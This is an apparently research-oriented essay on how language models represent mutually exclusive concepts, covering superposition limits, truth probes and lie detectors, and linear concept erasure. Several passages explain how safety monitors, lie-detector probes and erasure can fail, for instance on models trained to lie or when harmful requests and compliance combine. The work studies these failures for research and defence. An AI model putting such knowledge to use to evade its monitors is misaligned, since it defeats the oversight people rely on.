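bᵢ · activation = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + Σ zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ), summed over j ≠ i

The last term is the interference. The *reading error* is the largest difference, over all m features, between the probe's reading and the true strength zᵢ. Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions d keep this error below some ε for every allowed list of strengths. For a fixed ε, their answer is that

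- order k² log m dimensions are enough, and
- order k² log(m/k)/log k dimensions are necessary.

The number of stored features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, but the number active at once can grow only roughly as the square root of the number of dimensions.

The proof that k² log m dimensions are enough uses random vectors. A coin toss sets each coordinate of each storage vector to 1/√d or −1/√d, and the same vectors serve as probes. Each vector has length 1. The dot product of two of them is an average of d coin tosses, each counted as 1 or −1, so it is usually close to zero. The probability that its absolute value exceeds μ is at most 2e^(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so once d is above 4 ln m/μ², some set of tosses keeps every pair's dot product within μ of zero. At most k features interfere with any reading, which limits the error to kμ. Setting μ =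 ε/k limits the error to ε and gives a d of about 4k² ln m/ε².

The proof of the lower bound starts from the table of dot products bᵢ·aⱼ. It has m rows, but at most d of them can be linearly independent, because the vectors have only d dimensions. A 2003 theorem by Alon shows that a table with ones on its diagonal and only small numbers elsewhere must have many independent rows. So if d is too small, every group of about m/4k features contains a pair whose interference exceeds ε/k. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and links, then implies that there are enough such pairs for at least 2k features to interfere this strongly with a single probe. At least k of these push its reading in the same direction, so activating those k at full strength produces an error above ε.

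Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for yes-or-no features even when each probe only has to place activations on the correct side of a threshold. A nonlinear decoder needs only on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions.

The angles between storage vectors do not determine how much features interfere. One of the paper's constructions adds a large shared vector to every storage vector, and a different shared vector, nearly perpendicular to the first, to every probe. Any two storage vectors can then have a cosine of about 0.9 while the probes still read every feature accurately. If all the vectors must have length 1, the directions for different features must become nearly perpendicular as the error shrinks.

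### What exclusion saves

Suppose a network represents each input by ten attributes, such as language, topic and author, and each attribute has 10,000 mutually exclusive values. There are m = 100,000 features, but only k = 10 are active for any input. Ignoring constant factors, the quantity k² ln m is then 100 × 11.5, or about 1,150.

To keep the error below a half, the random construction needs about 18,400 dimensions, more than four times as many as Llama-3.1-8B has. That is still far fewer than the 100,000 dimensions that the same error limit would require if all 100,000 features could be active together, because the table of dot products would then need 100,000 independent rows.

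So far, exclusion has helped only by limiting the number of active features. The theorem covers every choice of ten features, even ten different languages at once, which exclusion rules out. A network can save more dimensions by giving each attribute its own block, with random storage vectors inside the block, because the ten active features come from ten different attributes. Only one other feature can then interfere with any reading, so the vectors can overlap by up to ε instead of ε/10. Each block needs about 4 ln(10,000)/ε² dimensions, or 147 for an error below a half. Ten blocks need about 1,470 in total, a twelfth of the earlier figure, because the number of dimensions now scales with k instead of k².

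Both savings assume that exclusion holds on the data, but this geometry doesn't enforce it. If a_French and a_German are the storage vectors for two languages, steering or an unusual input could produce an activation that contains a_French + a_German, and the probes for both languages would fire. A monitor could detect this violation, which it couldn't do if the two languages had opposite directions. But the guarantee for the other readings no longer holds. In the block design, interference from two active languages could lift the reading of an absent third above a threshold of a half.

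Interference grows as more features fire. In 1,150 dimensions, random vectors do not meet the worst-case guarantee for the 100,000 features, but they work on most inputs because positive and negative interference largely cancel. With k active features in d dimensions, interference behaves like random noise with a standard deviation of about √(k/d). If ten features are active at full strength and the threshold is 0.5, about one input in 240 would cause a false report among the 100,000 features.

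| Active features | Standard deviation of interference | Absent features reported | Active features missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.004 | almost none |
| 100 | 0.29 | about 4,500 | 4 or 5 |

With 100 active features, the readout would report thousands of absent ones, including many that exclude one another.

Small changes to many features can add up if they all interfere with the same reading, so an attacker doesn't need to activate features fully. Elhage and colleagues tested such attacks, limited to a tenth of the input's average length. As superposition formed, their toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable.

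### Allowing k options and excluding the rest

Far fewer dimensions can be enough when the readout only has to rank some options above the others. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, studied this in the last layer of a language model. After "the cat sat on the", for example, a few next words are plausible and the rest should have almost no probability. They found that the layer needs a minimum of exactly 2k dimensions to be able to divide the probability equally among any set of k words and exclude all the others. This holds for any vocabulary of at least 2k + 2 words.

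The allowed words must tie for the highest score. Multiplying all the scores by a large number then drives the probability of the other words towards zero. To arrange such ties, give word number t the vector (t, t², …, t²ᵏ). The activation supplies the coefficients, so the score is a polynomial in t of degree 2k. For example, let there be six words, of which only words 2 and 4 are allowed. The polynomial −(t − 2)²(t − 4)² gives these scores:

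| Word | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −9 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −9 | −64 |

The score must reach its maximum at each allowed word and fall on both sides. This requires a squared factor for each allowed word, which adds two to the polynomial's degree and so uses two dimensions. The constant term needs no dimension because it is the same for every word and doesn't affect the softmax. Adding more words to the vocabulary does not increase the number of dimensions needed.

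The word vectors are the corners of a *polytope*, and each allowed set must be the corners of one of its faces. A polytope is *k-neighbourly* if every set of up to k corners forms a face. A tetrahedron is 2-neighbourly because each pair of corners shares an edge, but a cube is not.

Radon's theorem rules out fewer than 2k dimensions. Any h + 2 word vectors in h dimensions include two separate groups whose convex hulls meet, and if h is below 2k, the smaller group has at most k words. Suppose an activation allowed only the words in the smaller group, perhaps along with a few from outside both groups. The point where the hulls meet would have the top score as a mixture of allowed words but a lower score as a mixture of excluded ones, which is impossible because an activation gives each point only one score.

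By this result, Gemma-2B, with 2,048 dimensions, could allow any set of up to 1,024 tokens and exclude the rest of its 256,000. But the margin between allowed and excluded tokens can be tiny. In the six-word example, the gap between the allowed words and word 3 is about seven millionths of the product of the activation's length and the longest word vector's length. A better choice of coordinates would widen the gap, but Zucchet and colleagues note that the margin in this construction shrinks very quickly as k grows. They also prove that on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions are enough for a vocabulary of m words when the activation may contain small errors. That proof uses random word vectors, which have much wider margins.

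Trained networks fall short of these ideals. Zucchet and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on artificial text in which the previous two words determined the probabilities of the next word. The transformer systematically gave some probability to words that could not come next, and its predictions were worse when more words could come next. Adding dimensions helped mainly in contexts with many possible next words.

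The same geometry limits image search. A *dual encoder*, such as OpenAI's CLIP, turns an image and a caption into separate vectors of length 1 and uses their dot product as a matching score. In *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, Lo (2026) examines when an image can score higher with the name of every object it shows than with the name of any object it doesn't. With N dimensions and at least N + 2 possible objects, vectors can meet this requirement for all scenes of up to k objects if and only if k is at most N/2. Lo credits the mathematics to two earlier publications.

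The smallest case that fails places four objects on a circle, such as car, dog, tree and house in that order. An image of a car and a tree would have to score higher with those two names than with "dog" and "house". The line from car to tree crosses the line from dog to house, so no flat boundary can separate the pairs. Four dimensions would remove the problem, and the 512 dimensions of some CLIP models are enough for scenes of 256 objects. Lo also proves that, within the limit, the vectors can be arranged so that each image scores higher with its own caption than with that of any other scene. An image of a red car and a blue dog would then score higher with its own caption than with "a blue car and a red dog". Having too few dimensions therefore doesn't explain why real models often confuse such captions.

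These results need only 2k dimensions because their requirements are weaker than those of Garg and colleagues. The encoder can assign each set of options its own activation, whereas linear storage requires a set's activation to be the sum of its members' vectors. The readout only compares scores with one another, so the cut-off between present and absent can vary between activations, while Garg and colleagues' probes have fixed thresholds. The margin must be positive but can be arbitrarily small.

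| Task, with k = 10 and m = 100,000 | Order of dimensions | Value before constants |
|---|---|---|
| Rank any k options above the rest, with freely chosen activations | 2k | 20 |
| The same, with small errors in the activations | k ln(m/k) | 92 |
| Recover any k summed features with a nonlinear decoder | k ln(m/k) | 92 |
| Read one value of each of k attributes linearly, using blocks | k ln(m/k) | 92 |
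| Read any k summed features linearly: necessary | k² ln(m/k)/ln k | 400 |
| Read any k summed features linearly: enough | k² ln m | 1,150 |

The first row is exact, but the others omit constants that may be large. The exclusions in the first two rows hold only at the activations chosen for each set, so the rest of the network must produce those activations accurately.

### Errors when concepts combine

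If interference makes some combinations hard to read, the geometry of concepts should help predict a model's mistakes. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial Concept Search*. They estimated a direction for each concept from examples of that concept alone, after subtracting the average activation of similar prompts. They then scored the interference in each combination without running the model on it. For each concept's direction, they averaged the absolute cosines with the other directions in the combination, and they used the highest average as the score.

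They first trained small transformers on SCAN, an artificial language of commands such as "jump left twice". They trained every model on the same number of examples but varied the share of distinct commands covered, from 4% to 80%. Models trained on more of the commands stored the basic concepts in directions closer to perpendicular. Each model was less accurate on commands with higher interference scores.

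The pattern also appeared in large language models. When a question required two linked facts, the angle between their representations predicted whether the model would combine them correctly. For questions asked in several languages, such as asking for the capital of Spain in Spanish, the angle between the representations of the fact and the language predicted whether the model would recall the answer.

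These correlations don't prove that interference causes the errors. Concepts that a model has rarely seen together might have overlapping directions and also be hard to combine for some other reason. The cosines also measure overlap between representations, and Garg and colleagues show that this overlap can be large without harming an ideal linear readout. Lu and colleagues accept this, but argue that real activations are noisy and that overlap makes features harder to recover from noise.

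The errors are a kind of accidental exclusion, in which the model fails to handle compatible concepts together. The interference score can't distinguish this from a real incompatibility, because it ignores the sign of the cosine and gives opposite directions the highest possible value. A safety monitor could fail in the same way. If harmful requests and compliance rarely occur together in training, training does little to keep their combination readable, so a monitor's accuracy on each concept separately is little evidence that it would detect both at once.

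## Do truth probes keep true and false apart?

"True" and "false" are probably the most studied pair of exclusive concepts in language models. Researchers usually train a truth probe on the last-token activations of statements labelled true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France". A single linear probe never assigns both labels to the same activation, even if its direction has nothing to do with truth.

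It is harder to ensure that a probe doesn't label both a statement and its negation true. They are separate inputs with activations x⁺ and x⁻, and both can fall in the half-space that the probe labels true. If we concatenate the activations into one vector, the conditions w·x⁺ > b and w·x⁻ > b define two half-spaces with perpendicular directions, because each condition uses a different part of the vector. Half-spaces can be disjoint only if their directions are opposite, so these two overlap. A linear truth probe can therefore keep statements apart from their negations for the pairs in the data, but not for every possible pair of activations.

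### Training on the exclusion itself

*Contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt introduced in 2022, looks for a direction that obeys this rule, without using any labels. The probe gives each statement a number between 0 and 1, p⁺ for the affirmative version and p⁻ for the negated one. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, give the loss for each pair as

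(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The squared bracket is zero when the two numbers add up to one. An output of 0.5 for every statement would also make it zero, so the other term penalises a pair unless one of its numbers is close to zero.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Sum term | Minimum term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
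| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The loss is zero only if one number is 1 and the other is 0, so CCS trains the probe to satisfy an exactly-one constraint. For a linear probe, the two numbers add up to 1 when the two activations lie on opposite sides of the boundary and equally far from it.

Properties other than truth can also satisfy this loss. For example, whether a statement contains the word *not* separates every pair perfectly. CCS prevents this by subtracting the average activation of the affirmative statements from each affirmative statement's activation, and doing the same for the negated statements. But a probe could still pick the affirmative statement in pairs about animals and the negated one in all other pairs. This probe would use the XOR of negation and an unrelated feature, and Marks found that a model's activations can still contain such XORs after a similar subtraction.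 Schouten and colleagues also cite a 2023 proof by Farquhar and colleagues that an arbitrary probe can match the loss of any CCS probe.

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) reports this problem in LLaMA-30b. Linear CCS probes trained on simple statements and their negations reached losses of 0.002 to 0.004. At a loss of 0.004, a probe can put a statement and its negation on the same side of 0.5 in at most about 3% of pairs, so the probes obeyed the exclusion almost perfectly. But they had separated statements from their negations by something other than truth, since their accuracy was only 53% to 56%. The minimum is 50% because the two labels can always be swapped.

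The final CCS score for a statement can also hide violations. It is usually the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, so a pair with 0.9 for both versions scores 0.5, which looks like uncertainty. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2025) measures contradictions directly. It pairs a harmful statement with an opposing safe one and appends "Yes" or "No" to each. The CCS loss links only the "Yes" and "No" versions of the same statement, so it does not penalize a probe for accepting both opposing statements.

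Their *Contradiction Index* multiplies the probe's scores for the two "Yes" versions, does the same for the two "No" versions, and adds the results. In their examples, "Yes" scores of 0.85 and 0.88 give an index of 0.77, and scores of 0.92 and 0.14 give 0.20. A probe that always outputs 0.5 also gets an index of 0.5, so a middling index could mean scores near 0.5 or frequent contradictions. Some of their pairs are rival generalisations instead of strict negations, so one can consistently reject both, but the index treats this as a contradiction.

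### Probes that reverse on negations

Levinstein and Herrmann also tested probes trained on labelled statements. These were small neural networks rather than linear probes. The table gives the probes' accuracy at the fourth-to-last layer of LLaMA-30b.

| Test statements | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, on a topic not used in training | 82% | 77% |
| Negated, after training on affirmative statements only | 37% | 46% |
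| Negated, after adding negations on another topic | 57% | 63% |

The probe gives a statement and its negation different labels only when it is right about both or wrong about both. So if it was also right about 82% of the affirmative versions of the negated statements, it must have given both statements the same label in at least 45% of pairs.

Truth probes could fail for three reasons. The model may have no consistent representation of truth. The probe may have learned a feature that only correlates with truth in its training data, or it may read a single axis that cannot represent statements as neither true nor false.

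The 37% accuracy suggests that the probe relies on a feature correlated with truth. If the activations contained no information about the truth of negated statements, the probe would be right about half the time. Reversing its answers would give 63% accuracy, so it does use relevant information, but in the wrong direction. The feature could be whether the names in a statement belong together, as "Berlin" and "Germany" do in both "Berlin is the capital of Germany" and "Berlin is not the capital of Germany". This feature correlates with truth in affirmative statements and with falsehood in negated ones.

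Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found a geometry that would produce such reversals. True and false statements separate along two directions. Along the general truth direction, true statements lie on one side whether or not they contain a negation. Along the other, the side on which true statements lie depends on their *polarity* (whether they are affirmative or negated), so true affirmative statements lie on the same side as false negated ones.

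Suppose the two directions are perpendicular, and true and false statements are twice as far apart along the polarity-dependent direction as along the other. If a probe's direction is the average representation of true affirmative statements minus the average for false ones, that direction is (1, 2), where the second coordinate is the polarity-dependent one.

| Statement | General truth | Polarity-dependent | Probe reading |
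|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Paris is in Spain (false) | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Paris is not in Spain (true) | 1 | −2 | −3 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −1 | 2 | 3 |

With a threshold of zero, the probe classifies both affirmative statements correctly and both negated ones incorrectly. It labels "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both as true.

In general, if the coordinates are ±g for general truth and ±p for the polarity-dependent direction, the probe's output for a true negated statement is g² − p². The probe labels negated statements backwards when p is larger than g, performs at chance on them when the two are equal, and labels them correctly but with a smaller margin when p is smaller. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements gives the direction (1, 0), which classifies all four kinds of statement correctly.

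A few negations in the training data may not be enough. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations about companies, their training data had 550 negations and about 16,000 affirmative statements. At that ratio, a probe based on averages would still have a direction close to (1, 2). Their neural networks could in principle have handled both kinds of statement, but with only 3% negations, training put little pressure on them to do so.

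*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) followed the two directions through the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 9%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and by layer 16 the general direction accounted for more.

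These shares correspond to p² and g² in the example, and the probes' behavior largely matched it. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities almost completely reversed the true and false labels on negated ones, but from the middle layers onward they worked well. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture in *Truth is Universal* describes a transitional stage in the model's processing.

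Separating truth from polarity also improves a classifier's accuracy. Bürger's summary of *Truth is Universal* reports that a classifier that learns both directions reached 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on lies that a model told in realistic scenarios. On those lies, an ordinary linear probe reached 79% and CCS reached 73%.

### How much depends on the model

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) disputes Levinstein and Herrmann's explanation. Bao, Zhang and colleagues argue that the inconsistency comes mainly from the model, and that simple probes can find a truth direction if the model has a consistent one. They tested eight Llama models on six topics: animal classes, cities, chemical element symbols, general facts, inventors and Spanish–English translations. For each topic, they trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements and tested them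 on the negated versions. A probe passed if its AUROC exceeded 0.5, which is chance level.

| Models | Topics passed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 |

The choice of probe made almost no difference from Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards. Bao and colleagues also tested probes on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. Probes for animal classes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on this copy, compared with 1.0 on the trained model, so the truth direction was not an artifact of the probes.

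The results fit the claim that more capable models represent truth more consistently, but the threshold for success is low, since a score of 0.51 is enough. The choice of layer also complicates the comparison. Bao and colleagues used layer 12 for Llama-3.1-8B and layer 13 for its instruct version, close to where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong. Success on four of six topics is unsurprising at those layers. A probe a few layers later might have succeeded on more, so a failure at one layer doesn't show that the whole model lacks a consistent representation.

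A probe can have a perfect AUROC on affirmative statements and on negated statements, yet still classify both a statement and its negation as true. Suppose it scores affirmative statements 1 when true and −1 when false, and negated statements 4 when true and 2 when false. Both AUROCs are perfect, but with a threshold of zero the probe classifies every negated statement as true, including the negation of every true statement. Testing whether a probe respects the exclusion requires applying the same threshold to each statement and its negation.

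The largest model in Bao and colleagues' study had 70 billion parameters. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four lie detectors, two of them activation probes, on 31 models with up to a trillion parameters. When prompts led the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. But both probes performed much worse on 13 models that Cooney had trained to say the opposite of what they believed. Greater capability therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe will work on a different kind of lie.

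Statements that involve counting give clearer evidence of a missing representation. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. Probes trained and tested on such statements had an AUROC near 1 when the list had two cities, but about 0.75 when it had five. Most of the drop came with the third city. Because the training and test statements were of the same kind, a change in a correlated feature can't explain the result. The model may not have computed the answer by the last token, or it may store the answer in a way that a linear probe can't read but a polynomial probe could.

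### Statements that are neither true nor false

A probe with one threshold must classify every statement as true or false, even "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", in which both names are invented. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) added a third class, "neither", for such statements. They tested 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters on three datasets, which covered city locations, uses of medicines and word definitions. Each dataset had true, false and "neither" statements in affirmative and negated form.

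Their multiclass probe, sAwMIL, works as follows:

1. It trains three linear classifiers, one for each class against everything else. These read every token, since the signal may not be strongest at the last one.
2. Within the statements of a class, it finds the tokens with the highest scores and trains the classifier again on those. Only tokens that complete the claim may count, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia".
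3. It rescales the three scores and uses softmax to turn them into probabilities for "true", "false" and "neither".
4. A calibration step called *conformal prediction* returns a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A set with two labels means that the probe is uncertain.

The three classifiers' half-spaces can overlap, but softmax replaces them with regions where one label scores highest, so the labels are mutually exclusive by construction. A calibrated set of labels may still contain both "true" and "false", but this means that the label is uncertain, not that both hold.

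Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compared this multiclass probe with two-class probes that had learned only "true" and "false". They added conformal prediction to the two-class probes too, so that unclear cases could count as "neither". Those probes still often confidently classified the invented statements as true or false. The multiclass probe was more accurate and transferred better to other datasets.

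sAwMIL's direction for "true" also affected what the models wrote. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad steered the activation just before the end of a statement and compared the effect on the correct ending with the effect on a random one. The two effects differed by 0.439 on a standardised scale when they used sAwMIL's direction, and by 0.155 when they used the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. Bürger and colleagues' truth-and-polarity method came close to sAwMIL, at 0.411, although it classified statements less well.

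One axis can represent three mutually exclusive classes as neighbouring intervals. The two-class probes failed because the activations for the "neither" class didn't lie in the middle interval of their axis. This supports the explanation that the probes' single axis can't separate the three classes in this data, in which case adding directions can help.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also argue that the directions for "true" and "false" are not exact opposites. If they were, their cosine would be −1, but it was higher in every dataset. For sAwMIL, the two directions had an *effective rank* of 1.93, where 1 means they lie on one axis and 2 means they are equally long and perpendicular.

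But mirror-image classes can produce the same result. Suppose the average activation is (1, 0) for "true", (−1, 0) for "false" and (0, 1) for "neither". A one-against-the-rest classifier could use the difference between its class's average and the average of the other two. The direction for "true" is then (1.5, −0.5) and the one for "false" is (−1.5, −0.5). Their cosine is −0.8 rather than −1 because both tilt away from "neither". Training each classifier to reject uninformative tokens as well, as sAwMIL does, could add a further shared tilt. The angle is good evidence that the three classes occupy more than one axis, but it doesn't show that the model encodes truth and falsehood asymmetrically.

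The "neither" class may not occupy a single region. In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) added statements from fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", to the same three datasets. In all 16 models, activations for statements with invented names were close to those for ordinary true and false statements, while activations for fictional statements were much farther away. One convex cell covering both groups might therefore include some true or false statements, as with the "none" class for languages.

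Dies and colleagues then tested how much a probe that separates "true" from "not true" depends on the labels. They relabelled one kind of "neither" statement as true, retrained the probe, and counted how many of its classifications changed.

| Dataset | Invented names relabelled | Fiction relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| City locations | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| Medicines | 12.2% | 1.3% |
| Word definitions | 40.6% | 8.2% |

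For word definitions, relabelling statements with invented names as true made the probe reject nearly half of the statements it had previously classified as true. This dataset had more statements with invented names (3,500) than true ones (2,469), so the relabelled statements made up most of the new "true" class. Their number alone doesn't explain the effect, because relabelling 2,448 fictional definitions changed far fewer classifications. The activations stayed the same, so the changes show that the probe's boundary depends on how researchers label unfamiliar statements, not that the model takes those statements to be true.

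### Truth in a context

"The children are wet" can be true of one picture and false of another, so true and false exclude each other only within a context. A probe that works in every context needs a truth direction that stays roughly the same, but several studies find that the direction changes between contexts.

In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) had four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters support or refute statements with and without a relevant passage. For each statement, they subtracted the activation before a false response from the one before a true response. They then measured the angle between the differences obtained with and without the passage. The angle was close to 90° in early layers and fell sharply in the middle layers, but never reached zero. It was larger when the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training.

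If the truth direction rotates by an angle θ and the separation between true and false stays the same length, a probe trained before the rotation detects cos θ times that separation, which is half at 60° and zero at 90°. Adding a passage generally increased the separation, which would offset part of this loss.

Adding an instruction to the prompt can also change a probe's truth direction. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on bare statements often did badly when the prompt first asked, "Is the following correct?" Probes trained with differently worded instructions had similar directions. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that probes transferred well between short conversations ending in a lie, but poorly to longer ones. The title of Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), *The Geometries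 of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, makes the more general claim that the directions for different tasks are perpendicular.

A truth probe's reading for a conclusion should change when a relevant premise is added, since the premise affects how likely the conclusion is. But Schouten and colleagues found that unrelated premises also changed the readings. When they moved a premise's activation along the probe's direction, the reading for the conclusion changed too, which suggests that the models partly use this direction to draw inferences.

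In role-play, a claim can be true for the character and false in reality without contradiction, so a lie detector has to track the right kind of truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight probes they tested failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character, so that the character could not help tell them apart. They call for training data in which truth does not vary together with other concepts, which fits the correlated-feature explanation.

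### Several rival answers

A question such as "What is the capital of Australia?" has many possible answers, but at most one is right. Each answer gives a separate activation, and the shape of a truth probe's half-space doesn't prevent several of them from falling inside it. For such questions, the CCS rule would have to require that the probabilities of all the answers add up to one. Applying the current rule to every pair of answers wouldn't work, because if each pair among three answers had to add up to one, all three probabilities would have to be 0.5.

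None of these studies reports how often a probe accepts two conflicting answers to the same question. Schouten and colleagues used school science questions with right and wrong answers, but judged each answer separately. Bao and colleagues took one right and one wrong answer to each of 2,850 multiple-choice questions and measured how well probes ranked right answers above wrong ones overall. This measure doesn't show whether a probe accepted both answers to a question.

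Bao and colleagues came closer with TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions. They sampled 20 answers to each question from Llama-3.1-8B. Of these, 55.29% were right, but the probe classified 80.26% as true, and 64.06% of those were right. So the probe accepted about 93% of the right answers and 65% of the wrong ones. Many questions probably had two incompatible answers and the probe accepted both, but these totals don't show how many. The model may have given the same wrong answer 20 times to some questions, and the probe could accept all 20 without accepting two that conflict.

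The counting statements also form mutually exclusive sets. For a list of five cities, only one of the six statements from "exactly 0" to "exactly 5" can be true. Poulis and colleagues' AUROC of 0.75 means that a true count scored higher than a random false one three times in four. It would score higher than all five false counts less often, about 43% of the time if the scores were independent and normally distributed with equal variance.

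A direct test would run a probe on every answer to a multiple-choice question and count how many score above a threshold fixed in advance. Picking only the highest-scoring answer would hide any violation of mutual exclusivity, as it does in a monitor with a single argmax.

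## Do concept erasure and steering respect exclusion?

Unlike probes, erasure and steering change activations. Mutually exclusive concepts complicate both methods because information about one concept is also information about the others. For example, if every text in a collection is in English, French or German, a text that is in neither English nor German must be in French.

### What linear erasure guarantees

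In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved that linear erasure succeeds, meaning that no linear probe can predict the concept better than a constant guess, if and only if every class has the same average activation.

Here, "better" means a lower *convex* loss, such as the cross-entropy loss that researchers usually train probes with. Replacing the predictions for a class with their average never increases the total of such a loss. Suppose a linear probe scores texts by whether they are French. Because the probe is linear, each class's average score is the score of its average activation. If both classes have the same average activation, averaging gives every text the same score, so a constant prediction does at least as well as the probe. If the average activations differ, a probe with a small weight along their difference has a lower loss than any constant prediction.

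LEACE is also the name of their method, which makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. For an activation x and an overall average μ, it computes

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

W whitens the activations, P keeps only the directions that correlate with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. The result can differ from deleting a direction. Suppose x₁ and the concept z are independent random signs, each 1 or −1, and x₂ = x₁ + z. The class averages differ only in x₂, but deleting x₂ would also remove the x₁ part of it, which is unrelated to z. LEACE replaces x₂ with x₁, which causes half the average squared change that deleting x₂ would.

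LEACE's guarantee applies to a linear classifier's loss, but not to its accuracy. Suppose 100 safe activations lie at 0 on a line, 99 unsafe ones lie at −1, and one unsafe outlier lies at 99. The outlier offsets the other unsafe activations, so both classes average 0 and LEACE changes nothing. Yet a threshold at −0.5 classifies 199 of the 200 activations correctly, missing only the outlier.

### A violation that linear erasure cannot see

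The exactly-one constraint gives a simpler example of failure. Take four equally likely activations, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and let the concept to erase be "exactly one coordinate is positive". The two activations with the concept average (0, 0), and so do the two without it. This already meets LEACE's criterion for erasure, so LEACE leaves all four unchanged, even though x₁x₂ is −1 exactly when the concept is present. If the coordinates stand for "harmful" and "refused", the concept is "this reply breaks the rule of refusing if and only if the request is harmful", and linear erasure would not remove it.

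The product is a nonlinear readout, so one might hope that a network's linear last layer could not recover the concept. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, showed that this hope fails as soon as the layer has more than two classes. Their construction uses the four activations above, or any four clusters in the same quadrants, and works in two steps:

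1. A softmax classifier with four classes gives each quadrant its own direction: (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), all multiplied by some number α.
2. A second linear classifier adds up the probabilities of the two quadrants where exactly one coordinate is positive.

With α = 2, the scores at (1, −1) are 4 for the correct quadrant, 0 for its two neighbours and −4 for the opposite one. Softmax then gives the correct quadrant a probability of 96%. The sum in the second step is 96% when exactly one coordinate is positive and 4% otherwise, and increasing α brings these values arbitrarily close to 100% and 0%.

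Comparing the scores leaks the concept, although the scores are linear and do not reveal it themselves. The same comparison makes argmax cells mutually exclusive. A language model's last layer compares scores for every token in its vocabulary, so the choice of token can still depend on a concept erased just before that layer. For a downstream classifier with only two classes, Ravfogel and colleagues prove that erasure limits the leak, provided the classifiers' probabilities can take only two values.

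They tested this on short biographies, each labelled with a gender and a profession. They erased gender from the activations of BERT, an early language model, until linear classifiers could predict it no more than 2 percentage points better than always guessing the more common gender. They then trained a softmax classifier, and a second classifier that took its output as input, to recover gender together. When the softmax classifier had four to eight classes, the pair recovered gender perfectly. In their two-class tests, classifiers trained only to predict professions leaked much less information about gender.

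Such leaks are easier when a network stores XORs. Marks's experiment produced the same pattern as the four activations above. Linear probes could no longer recover negation, but they could recover the speaker and the XOR of speaker and negation, which together determine negation.

### Erasing one rival, or all of them

Now put English, French and German at the corners of a triangle, with equally many texts in each, and erase only French. If French is at (1, 0), English at (−0.5, 0.87) and German at (−0.5, −0.87), LEACE removes the horizontal coordinate:

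| Language | Before | After erasing French |
|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| English | (−0.5, 0.87) | (0, 0.87) |
| German | (−0.5, −0.87) | (0, −0.87) |

After French is erased, no linear probe for it beats a constant guess. But one probe still detects English and another still detects German, so French can be identified as the text that neither detects. An argmax over the scores x₂, −x₂ and a constant 0.43 labels all three languages correctly. This works because the erased class always has the same average as everything else, which makes French look like an even mixture of English and German, and no other language in this collection does.

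Erasing the whole set of mutually exclusive classes together avoids this. For n classes, LEACE removes at most n − 1 dimensions, the same number that a simplex with n corners has. Belrose and colleagues used it to erase part-of-speech labels, such as noun and verb, from BERT. Each word has one of 18 labels, and LEACE removed 17 dimensions. An older method, which repeatedly finds a linear classifier and deletes its direction, removed 360 dimensions and still left the labels partly readable.

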